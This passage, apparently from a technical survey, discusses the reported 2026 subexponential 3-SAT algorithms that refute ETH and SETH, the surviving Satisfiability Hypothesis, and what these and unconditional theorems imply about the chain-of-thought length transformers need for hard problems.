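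### The sizes at which the algorithms become faster

A subexponential algorithm is eventually faster than every algorithm that takes time 2^(cn), but the inputs may have to be enormous. Within days of the announcement, several researchers calculated how large. Their results look contradictory because the researchers measured different things.

| Algorithm | What happens at this size | Size |
|---|---|---|
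| OpenAI, main text | it stops being an exhaustive search | about 2^(10^10) variables |
| OpenAI, Appendix D | it stops being an exhaustive search | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, Appendix D | the proven running time can fall below 2^n, for a bounded number of clauses per variable | 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, Appendix D | it beats the best older algorithms, for m = n (estimate) | 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses |
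| Anthropic, as published | it beats the best older algorithms, for m = n | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's changes | it beats the best older algorithms, for m = n | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, as published | it beats the best older algorithms, for any m (estimate) | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's changes | it beats the best older algorithms, for any m (estimate) | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

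The first two figures are Szeider's. He used OpenAI's own parameter choices to calculate how large n must be before the algorithm does anything other than try all assignments. The formula for the number of groups, √(log n) / (log log n)^2, shows roughly why n must be so large. Ignoring constants, it is still below 1 for n = 10^1,000, so there is nothing to split.

Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof in Appendix D and found that the running time it guarantees stays above 2^n until variables and clauses together number more than about 2^(10^9). Between 2^131,071 and that size, the algorithm no longer tries every assignment, but the proof doesn't show that it is faster than exhaustive search. The remaining figures, from Majdoddin, are for a harder comparison, with the best older algorithms, which already run much faster than 2^n.

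The ratio of clauses to variables also makes a big difference. With one clause per variable, Majdoddin's version of Anthropic's algorithm is faster than exhaustive search from 2^417 clauses. With 4.26 clauses per variable, where random 3-SAT formulas are hardest, it is faster only from 2^10,766 clauses. Formulas with an unlimited number of clauses require sparsification first, which explains the jump from 2^420 to 2^(8.6 × 10^9).

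Even the smallest of these sizes is too large to occur in practice. The number 2^420 is about 10^126, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Writing out the number of variables in a formula with 2^131,071 variables would take 39,457 digits.

Majdoddin's changes removed thousands of doublings without altering the structure of the recursion, but he also proved a limit on how far such improvements can go. The limit applies to a class of algorithms that includes all known constructions of Anthropic's type. In his model of the running time, no algorithm in this class can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. An algorithm of a different design might do better.

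### What the refutation removes

ETH, SETH and the counting version of ETH are false. Every lower bound whose proof assumes ETH has lost its support.

Fortnow stresses that the implications of ETH and SETH may still be true even though the hypotheses are false, but this doesn't hold for all of his examples. Under ETH, Clique (finding a given number of points that are all connected to each other) needs time 2^(cn) on networks with n points, for some c > 0. This bound is now false, because finding a clique is the same as finding an independent set after swapping connected and unconnected pairs, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems that gain subexponential algorithms. The translation into satisfiability needs one variable per point, a clause for each pair of points that can't both be chosen, and a circuit that counts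 the chosen points. The circuit adds a number of variables proportional to n, so the new algorithms still save time.

Another example is the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a list of n vectors with entries 0 and 1 contains two that never have a 1 in the same place. Comparing all pairs takes about n^2 steps. Under SETH, no algorithm could solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps once the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. The proof turns a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors into a fast algorithm for k-SAT. SETH is no longer a reason to believe this bound, but the bound may well be true. The proof doesn't work in the other direction, so the new k-SAT algorithms don't speed up orthogonal vectors.

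Anthropic's recursion also refutes a related conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis of Alman and Vassilevska Williams, which concerns the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Majdoddin observes that the recursion can count, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses. This takes subexponential time if the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables.

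SETH covers only clauses of fixed length. A weaker conjecture, for clauses of any length, is that no algorithm decides satisfiability in time 2^((1−ε)n) multiplied by a polynomial in the number of clauses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is still open. Anthropic's algorithm has a factor of k^2 in its exponent, so its bound becomes useless if the clause length k grows even modestly with n.

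### Problems that gain nothing

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily speed up every problem in NP, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete, because the savings are so small that most translations into 3-SAT cancel them.

Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. If the numbers have about n digits each, a circuit that adds them has on the order of n^2 gates, and the corresponding formula has about n^2 variables. For large n, 2^(n^2/√(log n)) steps is far more than the roughly 2^(n/2) steps that the best known algorithm takes.

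Much smaller increases also cancel the gain. A tour of n cities takes about n log n bits to write down, because naming each city takes about log n bits. With N = n log n variables, even the better bound for sparse formulas has an exponent of around

N / √(log N) ≈ n √(log n),

which grows faster than n. The best algorithms for the Travelling Salesman problem take about 2^n steps, so going through 3-SAT is slower. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes the same obstacle for several problems in which the chosen points of a network must form a connected whole. The natural way to express connectedness is to let every point name its neighbour in a tree, and this again takes about n log n variables.

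The refutation does give a small general speed-up if we measure problems by the time it takes to check a certificate. Suppose a multitape Turing machine that is allowed to guess solves a problem in T steps. Trying all its guesses takes time 2^(O(T)). Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that an ordinary machine can now solve the problem in time 2^(O(T (log log T)^3 / √(log T))). For Subset Sum, T is again about n^2 if the numbers are that long, so the speed-up doesn't help there either.

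P versus NP remains open. ETH would have implied P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could still be true even though ETH is false, and the new algorithms are still very far from polynomial time. For n = 10^100, brute force has an exponent of 10^100, and the new algorithms' exponent is at best about a third of that if the hidden constant is 1. Fortnow notes that solving every NP problem in subexponential time would take a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and OpenAI's result isn't close. The new algorithms don't even reduce the exponent by a factor of a fixed power of n, so they are compatible with the older and weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis.

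## Chain lengths for hard problems under ETH and under the hypothesis that survives it

The algorithms of October 2026 refuted ETH but did not refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), an older and weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. In its modern form, SH states that no algorithm decides 3-SAT on n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))), for any constant ε > 0. ETH and SH translate into chain lengths by the same calculation.

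### From running time to chain length

Suppose every algorithm for a problem needs time 2^(g(n)) on inputs of size n, and a fixed transformer solves the problem with t tokens. By the square-root rule, a computer can reproduce the chain in about t^2 steps, apart from a factor n^a for some constant a. So t^2 · n^a must be at least 2^(g(n)), which gives

log2 t ≥ g(n)/2 − (a/2) log2 n.

The last term hardly matters if g grows faster than log n. In the other direction, an algorithm that takes T steps on a Turing machine gives a chain of about T tokens.

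Under ETH, g(n) = cn, so 3-SAT needed chains of about 2^(cn/2) tokens. That argument no longer holds, and the bound is false in Merrill and Sabharwal's model. The new algorithms take time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), and a transformer can simulate them with a chain of length 2^(o(n)), under the usual conditions for simulating a Turing machine, such as saturated attention. Rewriting the published algorithms for a Turing machine may raise their running time to a fixed power, which changes only the constant in the exponent.

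Under SH, chains of length O(2^(n^(1−ε))) are not enough for 3-SAT, for any ε > 0. Taking the square root does not weaken the bound here. Suppose that chains of 2^(n^0.9) tokens were enough, so that ε = 0.1. Reproducing such a chain would take about 2^(2n^0.9) steps. Once n exceeds 2^20, or about a million, n^0.05 is greater than 2, so 2n^0.9 is less than n^0.95. For large n, the whole simulation, including the polynomial factors, would therefore take less than 2^(n^0.96) steps, which contradicts SH. Under ETH, the bound had cn/2 in place of cn because squaring the chain length doubled the constant in the exponent, but SH doesn't specify a constant.

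In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, the converse also holds, because an algorithm that violated SH would give a chain with about as many tokens as the algorithm has steps. So SH holds exactly when no fixed transformer decides 3-SAT with O(2^(n^(1−ε))) tokens for any ε > 0.

If SH is true, little uncertainty remains about log2 t in terms of powers of n. log2 t can't stay below n^0.99, or n to any other fixed exponent less than 1, but it needn't exceed a constant times n log log n / √(log n). For example, chains of 2^(n/(log n)^5) tokens would be compatible with both SH and the new algorithms.

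### The equivalence of SH and Weak ETH

Stearns and Hunt originally stated SH for formulas with clauses of any length, and measured time by the length L of the formula. They defined a problem's power index as the infimum of all α for which some algorithm solves the problem in time O(2^(L^α)). Under SH, satisfiability has power index 1. After the refutation, several researchers proposed the version for 3-SAT, which measures time by the number of variables n, under the name Weak ETH. In November 2026, Brunner and colleagues (the MIT Hardness Group) proved that the two versions are equivalent.

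Long clauses are easy to handle in the proof, since new variables can split them into clauses of three literals while lengthening the formula only by a constant factor. It is harder to convert a time bound in terms of the formula's length L into one in terms of its number of variables n. A 3-SAT formula can have about n^3 clauses, so an algorithm that takes 2^(L^0.9) steps might take 2^(n^2.7), which is far worse than trying all 2^n assignments.

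Sparsification reduces the number of clauses, but in its usual form it produces up to 2^(ηn) formulas for some constant η > 0, which is more than 2^(n^(1−ε)). Brunner and colleagues therefore set η = n^(−δ) for a small constant δ, so that η shrinks as n grows. This gives about 2^(n^(1−δ)) formulas with about n^(1+Cδ) clauses each, where C is a constant.

For example, suppose C = 4 and some algorithm takes 2^(s^0.9) steps on formulas of size s, where size is the number of variables plus clauses. With δ = 0.02, there are about 2^(n^0.98) formulas with about n^1.08 clauses each, and the algorithm takes about 2^(n^0.972) steps on each. The total is less than 2^(n^0.99) for large n, which contradicts Weak ETH.

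### How reductions change the exponent

Brunner and colleagues also proved a general rule for extending bounds to other problems. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size N, where N is about s^b. If SH is true, no algorithm solves the target problem in time 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))) for any ε > 0, because it would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s^(1−bε))), which SH rules out. Squaring doesn't affect bounds of this form, so the rule also applies to chain lengths.

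**Linear growth in planning.** A 3-SAT formula translates easily into STRIPS, a planning language of conditions and operators. Each variable x gets three conditions, "x is unset", "x is true" and "x is false", and two operators, one that changes x from unset to true and one that changes it from unset to false. Each clause gets a condition "satisfied" and, for each of its literals, an operator that can make this condition true once the literal is true. All variables start unset, and the goal is to satisfy every clause. A plan exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

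With n variables and m clauses, this makes 3n + m conditions and up to 2n + 3m operators, so N = 5n + 4m and b = 1. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses becomes a planning problem with 730 conditions and 1,490 operators. Under SH, deciding whether a plan exists takes chains longer than 2^(N^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0. The plans themselves are short, and if one exists for the 100-variable formula, 530 operators are enough, one for each variable and each clause.

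**Quadratic growth for regular expressions.** A string of n zeros and ones can represent an assignment. Each clause with three different variables rules out the assignments that make all its literals false, which have fixed digits in three places and arbitrary digits elsewhere. For four variables, the clause (x ∨ y ∨ z) rules out the strings that match `000(0|1)`. Joining the expressions for all clauses with "or" gives an expression that matches the assignments that violate at least one clause. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this expression is equivalent to one that matches every string of length n.

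Each clause now takes up to 5n characters, because every arbitrary digit needs the five characters `(0|1)`. The total is about 5nm characters, or roughly 210,000 for 100 variables and 430 clauses. N therefore grows like s^2, so b = 2, and SH rules out chains of length 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) for deciding equivalence. These expressions don't use the symbol for unlimited repetition. A shorter translation that does could give a higher exponent, so this bound may be well below the true chain length.

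When reductions follow one another, their values of b multiply, so two reductions with quadratic growth give b = 4 and an exponent of only 1/4. Among the published reductions that Brunner and colleagues list, those to 3-colouring and Independent Set have linear growth. The reduction to planar 3-SAT, where the network of variables and clauses can be drawn without crossing lines, has quadratic growth. The reduction to Terrain Guarding, the geometric problem of placing guards on a hilly landscape, has cubic growth.

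SH does not distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. This sometimes helps, since a reduction with growth s log s gives the same exponent as one with linear growth, but it also makes some lower bounds weaker. In k × k Clique, the points of a network form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to decide whether one can choose a point from each row so that all k are connected to each other. There are k^k = 2^(k log k) choices. ETH implied that no algorithm takes time 2^(o(k log k)), while SH excludes only time 2^(k^(1−ε)), so an algorithm that takes time 2^k would be consistent with it.

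### When quantifiers alternate

Satisfiability is a special case of TQBF, so the bound for 3-SAT applies to TQBF without any growth in size. Under SH, TQBF on n variables has no chains of length O(2^(n^(1−ε))). This is much stronger than the bound from P ≠ PSPACE, which implies only that the length is superpolynomial.

The two problems may differ greatly, because the new algorithms help much less when quantifiers alternate. The broadest known consequence of these algorithms is a theorem in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026). If a multitape machine that can guess solves a problem in t steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in time 2^(O(t/√(log t))). This improves on Subercaseaux's earlier observation, which had extra log log t factors in the exponent.

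The best known direct translation of the machine's run into 3-SAT needs about t log t variables, and this increase outweighs the saving. Strassle and Subercaseaux instead cut the run into t/b periods of b steps, and the tapes into blocks of b cells. Each head ends a period in the block where it started or in a neighbouring one, which gives 2^(O(t/b)) possible patterns of movement, and they try them all. Once the pattern is fixed, a separate circuit can check each period, and the whole problem has only O(t) variables. A more general form of the new algorithms solves such problems with the same saving as for 3-SAT.

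A machine's guesses correspond to ∃ variables, so the theorem covers a single block of ∃ quantifiers. With more blocks, the new algorithms can still speed up the search over the last one. Suppose a formula has n/2 ∀ variables, then n/2 ∃ variables, then clauses with three literals. One can go through all 2^(n/2) settings of the ∀ variables and solve a 3-SAT problem with n/2 variables for each. This takes 2^(n/2 + o(n)) steps instead of 2^n. But if the quantifiers alternate after every variable, the last block has just one variable and the saving disappears.

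The new algorithms also can't remove the quantifier blocks one after another, as a polynomial-time test could if P = NP. A subexponential test for the last block becomes a formula of size 2^(o(n)), with about as many variables, so running a satisfiability algorithm on it would take far longer than exhaustive search on the original formula. The new algorithms therefore don't refute the natural analogue of ETH for quantified formulas, which is that TQBF needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. If this analogue is true, TQBF needs chains of about 2^(cn/2) tokens, the same bound that ETH gave.

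A published conjecture comes close to this. In *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, Chen, Rothblum and colleagues study what such hypotheses imply about replacing randomised algorithms with deterministic ones. According to Brunner and colleagues, one of the paper's results assumes that, for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm solves TQBF in time 2^(L/(log L)^c), where L is the formula's length in bits. The corresponding chain length is about 2^(L/(2(log L)^c)). SH cannot give this bound because it ignores powers of log L.

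The next table compares the assumptions. N is the size of the instance, and c is a positive constant that differs from row to row. In the SH column, the stated chain length is too short for every ε > 0.

| Problem and measure of size | Under ETH (refuted) | Under SH | Under P ≠ PSPACE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, n variables | 2^(cn/2) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) | no bound |
| 3-colouring, N points | 2^(cN/2) | 2^(N^(1−ε)) | no bound |
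| Planar 3-SAT, N variables | 2^(c√N/2) | 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) | no bound |
| TQBF, n variables | 2^(cn/2) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) | superpolynomial |
| STRIPS planning, N conditions and operators | 2^(cN/2) | 2^(N^(1−ε)) | superpolynomial |
| Equivalence of regular expressions, N characters (translation above) | 2^(c√N/2) | 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) | superpolynomial |

### An illustration with 100 and 200 variables

None of these bounds gives a number of tokens for a particular formula. To get a sense of scale, we can look at the best algorithms for formulas of realistic size. PPSZ, named after its four inventors, sets the variables in random order. If a few clauses already determine a variable's value, it uses that value, and otherwise it guesses. Jiang and Cai (2026), in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, proved that repeated runs solve 3-SAT in about 1.30703^n steps, ignoring polynomial factors. At one token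 per step and 100 tokens per second, this gives the following figures:

| Variables | 1.30703^n tokens | Writing time | Square root of the number of tokens | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 × 10^11 | 135 years | 650,000 | under 2 hours |
| 200 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 57 trillion years | 4.3 × 10^11 | 135 years |

These figures are an illustration, not a lower bound. Even if no algorithm could beat 1.30703^n, the square-root rule would guarantee only the smaller number of tokens, and someone may still find a faster algorithm. Many formulas with 200 variables are far easier than the worst case. The calculation also leaves out polynomial factors, which can be large for PPSZ. Because PPSZ makes random guesses, a model that picks its tokens deterministically couldn't run it directly. The best deterministic bound that Majdoddin cites is 2^(0.4092n), or about 2.1 × 10^12 steps for 100 variables.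 The subexponential algorithms make no difference at these sizes.

SH gives no usable figure here either. For n = 100, 2^(n^0.9) is about 10^19, far more than the 4.3 × 10^11 steps in the table. This is consistent with SH, which describes what happens as n grows without limit. 2^(n^0.9) drops below 1.30703^n only at about 13,500 variables.

### Problems that gained subexponential algorithms

A subexponential algorithm for a problem refutes the exponential lower bound on chain length that ETH implied for it, as happened with 3-SAT. Vertex Cover and Independent Set were easy cases because one variable per vertex is enough to describe a solution, but other problems required new ideas.

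Cluster Editing asks whether adding or deleting at most k connections can turn a network into separate groups, where every point is connected to all the others in its group and to none outside it. The fastest previous algorithm took about 1.62^k steps, and ETH ruled out 2^(o(k)). Firbas and Sorge (2026), in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*, found an algorithm that takes 2^(o(k)) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. This doesn't follow directly from the 3-SAT result, because even after the network has shrunk to about k points, describing how they divide into groups takes about k log k bits, enough to cancel out the small saving from the 3-SAT algorithm.

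Firbas and Sorge first split the problem into many sparser ones, much as sparsification does for 3-SAT. In a sparse network, each point belongs to a limited number of plausible small groups, so one variable per group is enough. They guess the few large groups separately. The number of clauses in the resulting formulas is proportional to k, but the constant exceeds 2^6000 even in the simplest case, so the gain is purely theoretical.

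In Exact-One Hitting Set, the task is to select elements so that every given set contains exactly one of them. The obstacle was that translating large sets into clauses of three literals could require about r^2 variables for r elements. In *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026) use the fact that OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions. They construct two formulas with at most 2r variables each, such that selections that miss a set contribute equally to both counts. Subtracting one count from the other therefore gives the number of valid selections. The calculation takes 2^(o(r)) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the input length.

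No known algorithm solves k × k Clique in general in 2^(o(k log k)) time. Another problem is to find a smallest connected set of points such that every point outside the set has a neighbour in it. The fastest algorithm for it in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* takes about 1.6991^n steps, down from 1.8139^n but still exponential.

### Other assumptions that can replace ETH

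Stefan Szeider proposed keeping the old bound for k × k Clique as a separate conjecture, that no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(o(k log k)). Squaring a chain length of this form gives a function of the same form, so the conjecture also rules out solving the problem with chains of 2^(o(k log k)) tokens. The conjecture preserves the logarithmic factors that SH loses.

If SH fails, Brunner and colleagues suggest conjecturing a smaller power index. For example, if someone found an algorithm that decides satisfiability in time 2^(L^0.7), one could still conjecture that the power index is at least 0.5. Under that conjecture, chains would have to be longer than 2^(L^(0.5−ε)) for every ε > 0.

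Another option is FPT ≠ W[1], the standard hardness assumption for problems in which one part of the input, such as the size of the solution, stays small. Clique is the problem of finding k points in a network of n that are all connected to each other. Trying every group of k points takes about n^k steps. Under FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves Clique in F(k) · n^a steps, for any computable function F and any constant a that doesn't depend on k. An algorithm that takes 2^(2^k) · n^3 steps would refute the assumption, but one that takes n^(k/100) steps would not.

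This carries over to chains because the square of F(k) · n^a is F(k)^2 · n^(2a), which has the same form. If FPT ≠ W[1], no fixed transformer decides Clique with F(k) · n^a tokens. This assumption has survived recent progress on Clique. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports that new algorithms refuted the k-Clique Hypothesis, a more precise prediction about the exponent. These algorithms reduce the constant that multiplies k in the exponent, but the exponent still grows with k.

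*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) shows that many of the old bounds also follow from this assumption. For satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length, it even gives a bound nearly as strong as ETH, because such formulas can describe Clique with very few variables. Each of the k chosen points is given a number with log2 n bits, so the formula uses k log2 n variables. For each pair of positions and each pair of points that may not occur together, a clause with 2 log2 n literals forbids that choice.

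For n = 1,024 and k = 8, this takes 80 variables, and each clause has 20 literals. If an algorithm could decide satisfiability with N variables in 2^(N/8) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the formula's length, the exponential part would be 2^10 = 1,024, which equals n. For every k, a subexponential algorithm would bring the exponent below N/k, and so the exponential part below n, once N is large enough. Clique would then take F(k) · n^a steps, provided that one can compute how large N must be for each k. The algorithms that refuted ETH don't do this, because they need clauses of fixed length and the clauses here get longer as n grows.

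With that proviso, if FPT ≠ W[1], then chains of 2^(o(n)) · poly(formula length) tokens can't solve satisfiability on n variables with clauses of any length. This problem is a special case of TQBF with such clauses, so the bound applies there too. Molter notes that the k × k Clique conjecture implies FPT ≠ W[1], but that direct encodings of Clique aren't enough to derive SH from FPT ≠ W[1].

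## What can be proved about chain length without any conjecture

The bounds for satisfiability, planning and quantified formulas all depend on conjectures, and the refutation of ETH showed that even a widely trusted conjecture can be false. Other limits on chain length are theorems. They cover some problems that are provably outside P, some that a simple program solves almost instantly, and tasks with very long answers.

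### The time hierarchy theorem

In its usual modern form, the time hierarchy theorem states that TIME(t2) contains problems outside TIME(t1) whenever t1 · log t1 grows more slowly than t2. For example, a Turing machine can solve some problem in time n^7 that no Turing machine can solve in time n^6.5.

The proof constructs such a problem. Each input w is a description of a Turing machine M followed by any amount of padding. A simulator runs M on w, with a limit of about t2 steps for the whole simulation. If M answers yes in time, the simulator answers no, and in all other cases it answers yes. Suppose some machine M solved this problem in time t1. Given its own description with enough padding, the simulator would finish running M and then give the opposite answer, so M would be wrong on that input. The factor log t1 appears because simulating a machine takes slightly longer than running it.

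The square-root rule extends the theorem to chains. If a transformer solved the n^7 problem with n^3 tokens, a machine could reproduce the chain in about n^6 steps, which is too few, so the problem needs more than n^3 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that, for every a, some problems need chains of at least n^a tokens. No single polynomial bound on chain length is therefore enough for every problem in P.

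### A hierarchy for chains of thought

Le and colleagues proved a much finer version. For every ε > 0 and every reasonable length r(n) ≥ n,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)),

where ⊊ means that the second class contains the first and is strictly larger. With n^1.01 tokens, transformers can solve some problem that they can't solve with O(n) tokens.

The proof doesn't construct a problem by reversing answers, because there is no clean notion of a transformer that reads a description of another transformer and runs it step by step. Le and colleagues go through Turing machines instead. The simulations in both directions give

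CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r^3) ⊆ CoT(r^3) ⊆ TIME(r^9) ⊆ CoT(r^9).

Simulating a chain takes r^2 time, up to logarithmic factors, so r^3 is a generous upper bound. If CoT(r) equaled CoT(r^9), all five classes would be equal, including TIME(r^3) and TIME(r^9), which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem.

The exponent 9 is larger than necessary. If we use the quadratic bound on simulation time and only one simulation in each direction, we get CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(2+δ)) for every δ > 0. But this argument can't separate n tokens from n^2 tokens, because simulating a chain of n tokens may take about n^2 steps.

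Padding the input closes the gap. Suppose that transformers could solve no more problems with n^1.5 tokens than with n. If a transformer solves a problem with m^2 tokens on inputs of length m, we can pad each input with about m^(4/3) stars. An input of 1,000 symbols gets 10,000 stars, for a total length of 11,000. The original chain of 1,000^2 = 1 million tokens is shorter than 11,000^1.5, or about 1.15 million. The padded problem therefore belongs to CoT(n^1.5), so by assumption some transformer solves it with a number of tokens proportional to the padded length.

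To solve the original problem, a transformer can first write the stars and then continue like the transformer for padded inputs. This takes on the order of m^(4/3) tokens, which is less than m^1.5. So n^2 tokens would be no more powerful than n^1.5, and therefore no more powerful than n. Repeating the argument extends the equality to n^3, n^5 and n^9, which contradicts the direct argument. If we start from n^1.01 instead of n^1.5, it takes ten rounds to get past n^9.

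Most of the work in the proof is adapting padding to transformers. The padding stars would distort the attention averages, so the construction hides them from the original layers. It also copies the result at the last real symbol to the last star, so that the chain starts with the correct token. The theorem relies on simulations in both directions, so it requires saturated attention and the other conditions for imitating a Turing machine. It is not known whether a similar hierarchy holds for chains shorter than the input, or whether increasing the length by only a few logarithmic factors always helps.

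### Generalised chess

The hierarchy theorems prove that some problems need long chains, but the problems in their proofs are artificial. EXPTIME-complete problems provide more natural examples. Generalised chess is played on an N × N board, the number of pieces other than kings can grow with the board, and a game can last any number of moves. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete.

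The problem is in EXPTIME because a computer can work backwards through all positions. It first marks the positions that a player has already won, then those from which a player can move to a marked win or can't avoid a marked loss, and so on. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(N^2) arrangements, which is exponential in the size of the board.

If a transformer decided generalised chess with a polynomial number of tokens, the problem would be in P. Every problem in EXPTIME would then be in P too, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. So generalised chess needs chains of superpolynomial length, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

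The same theorem gives a growth rate. Let D be a problem that a machine can solve in time 2^(2n) but not in time 2^n. Since D is in EXPTIME, a polynomial-time reduction turns its inputs of length n into chess positions of description length at most about n^b, for some constant b. Suppose chains of 2^(s^δ) tokens were enough for positions of length s, for some δ < 1/b. Reproducing such a chain would take about 2^(2n^(bδ)) steps. Since bδ is less than 1, this is below 2^n for large n, so D could be solved in time 2^n, which contradicts the choice of D. For b = 4, this rules out every exponent δ below 1/4. The bound has the same form as those that follow from SH, but it doesn't depend on a conjecture. It applies to the worst case on growing boards, not to ordinary 8 × 8 chess.

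This argument doesn't work for TQBF. EXPTIME contains every problem that a machine can solve in time 2^(2n), including D. PSPACE limits memory instead of time, and the obvious way to solve D may use about as many memory cells as steps. Nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE is outside P. If P = PSPACE, TQBF would have chains of polynomial length, but generalised chess still wouldn't.

As with checkers, if the rules end the game after polynomially many moves, the problem is in PSPACE, and the unconditional bound no longer applies.

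A more practical example is deciding whether two regular expressions are equivalent when they can include a symbol for "repeat this part twice". This problem is complete for exponential memory. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved with exponential memory but not with polynomial memory, and P lies inside PSPACE. So this problem also needs superpolynomial chains without any conjecture, whereas the same conclusion for ordinary regular expressions depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE.

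### Problems that need any chain at all

Lower bounds on running time are of little help for easy problems. The square-root rule requires a bound well above n^2, and hardly any such bounds have been proved unconditionally for natural problems in P. Even the n^(2−ε) bound that follows from Williams's theorem falls just short. Researchers have therefore turned to studying how information moves through a transformer.

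*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first unconditional proof that a chain of thought can help a multi-layer decoder. The input contains tables for L functions, and each result determines where to look in the next table. The table for the last function comes first. Since a position in a decoder can't use later positions, the model can't work out the results while reading the tables. A small transformer with one layer can do the task with L chain-of-thought steps, and one with L + 1 layers can do it without a chain. A transformer with L layers and no chain fails if it is too small for the length of the input.

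"Too small" means that the product of the number of attention heads, the length of their lists of numbers, and the bits per number is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For two layers, this limit is n^(1/256). The theorem therefore applies to a two-layer model whose product is 1,000 only if the input has at least 10^768 tokens, so it answers a question of principle without restricting any model in use.

### Linear bounds for hard attention

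Transformers read the whole input in parallel, so they don't always need a chain as long as the input, even when every input symbol matters. For example, a single attention head can detect whether a string of bits contains a 0 without any chain. But Amiri and colleagues proved that parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s is even, requires a chain of linear length if every head attends only to the position with the highest score.

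They use random restrictions, a technique from the study of logic circuits. A restriction fixes some input bits and leaves the others free. Fixing bits at random, with suitable probabilities, has a positive chance of making the network much simpler, so at least one restriction must do so. Building on earlier work by Hahn, one of the group, they show that fixing a small fraction of the bits can make every number computed on the input depend on at most c free bits, where c is a constant that doesn't grow with the input.

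The proof then fixes the chain token by token:

1. For a head in the first layer, find the position that can reach the highest attention score for any setting of the free bits.
2. Fix the at most c bits that produce this score. The head now attends to this position whatever the remaining bits are.
3. Do the same for every head in every layer. This determines the next token.
4. Continue with the following token.

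With H heads in each of L layers, each token uses up at most c × H × L bits. Suppose the first restriction leaves 9,000 of 10,000 bits free, c = 10 and H × L = 20. A chain of 40 tokens then uses up at most 8,000 bits, so the answer is fixed while at least 1,000 bits are still free. Flipping any one of those bits changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some input. In this example, a correct chain needs at least 45 tokens, and in general the minimum grows in proportion to n.

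The value c = 10 is only an illustration. In the proof, c grows rapidly with the number of layers. For binary input, it is at least 3 after one layer, 27 after two and 3.6 billion after three. The theorem establishes how chain length must grow, but for deep models the proof gives no useful minimum at realistic input sizes.

Amiri and colleagues apply the method to several other problems:

| Problem | Minimum chain length | Known chain length |
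|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | order of N | order of N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | order of N | order of N log N |
| Median of N numbers | order of N | order of N |
| Path between two points in a network without cycles, with E connections and V points | order of E log V | order of E log V |

The bound for paths comes from expressing parity as a path problem. For each bit, the network has an "even" point and an "odd" point. If the bit is 0, connections lead from even to even and from odd to odd, and if it is 1, they cross over. A path from the first even point to the last even point exists exactly when the number of 1s is even.

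In the hard-attention model, every problem that a finite automaton can solve either needs no chain or needs one of at least linear length.

The length a chain needs also depends on its content. Some researchers have had models write filler tokens, such as dots, to gain computing time. Amiri and colleagues proved that with hard attention, solving parity this way takes a superpolynomial number of dots, while a chain that records the running parity needs only about N tokens. Dots add positions where the model can compute in parallel, but they don't carry results from one step to the next.

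Trained softmax transformers behaved similarly. Small models learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits from chains that recorded the running parity after every bit, and still succeeded when the chains kept only about every third value. Sparser chains generally failed. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, solved parity, multiplication and median problems with chains that grew at least linearly. For multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 used the school method, which takes a quadratic number of steps. Its performance dropped sharply from ten digits up.

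These experiments don't extend the theorem to softmax attention. Some theoretical constructions with other kinds of attention compute parity without any chain. In practice, transformers fail to learn such solutions for long inputs, because very small changes to the weights would ruin them. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether chains of sublinear length could be learnable under a different model of transformers.

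### Limits on information per token

Tomlinson and colleagues use a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information about earlier text can influence each new token. For any split of the text into a prefix and a suffix, the next token may depend on the whole suffix, a summary of the prefix that is *a* bits long, and at most *b* individual tokens from the prefix. The choice of these tokens may depend on the suffix, but the summary may not. Both *a* and *b* stay constant as the input grows.

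In this model, three problems need chains of at least linear length:

- **Majority:** does a string contain more 1s than 0s?
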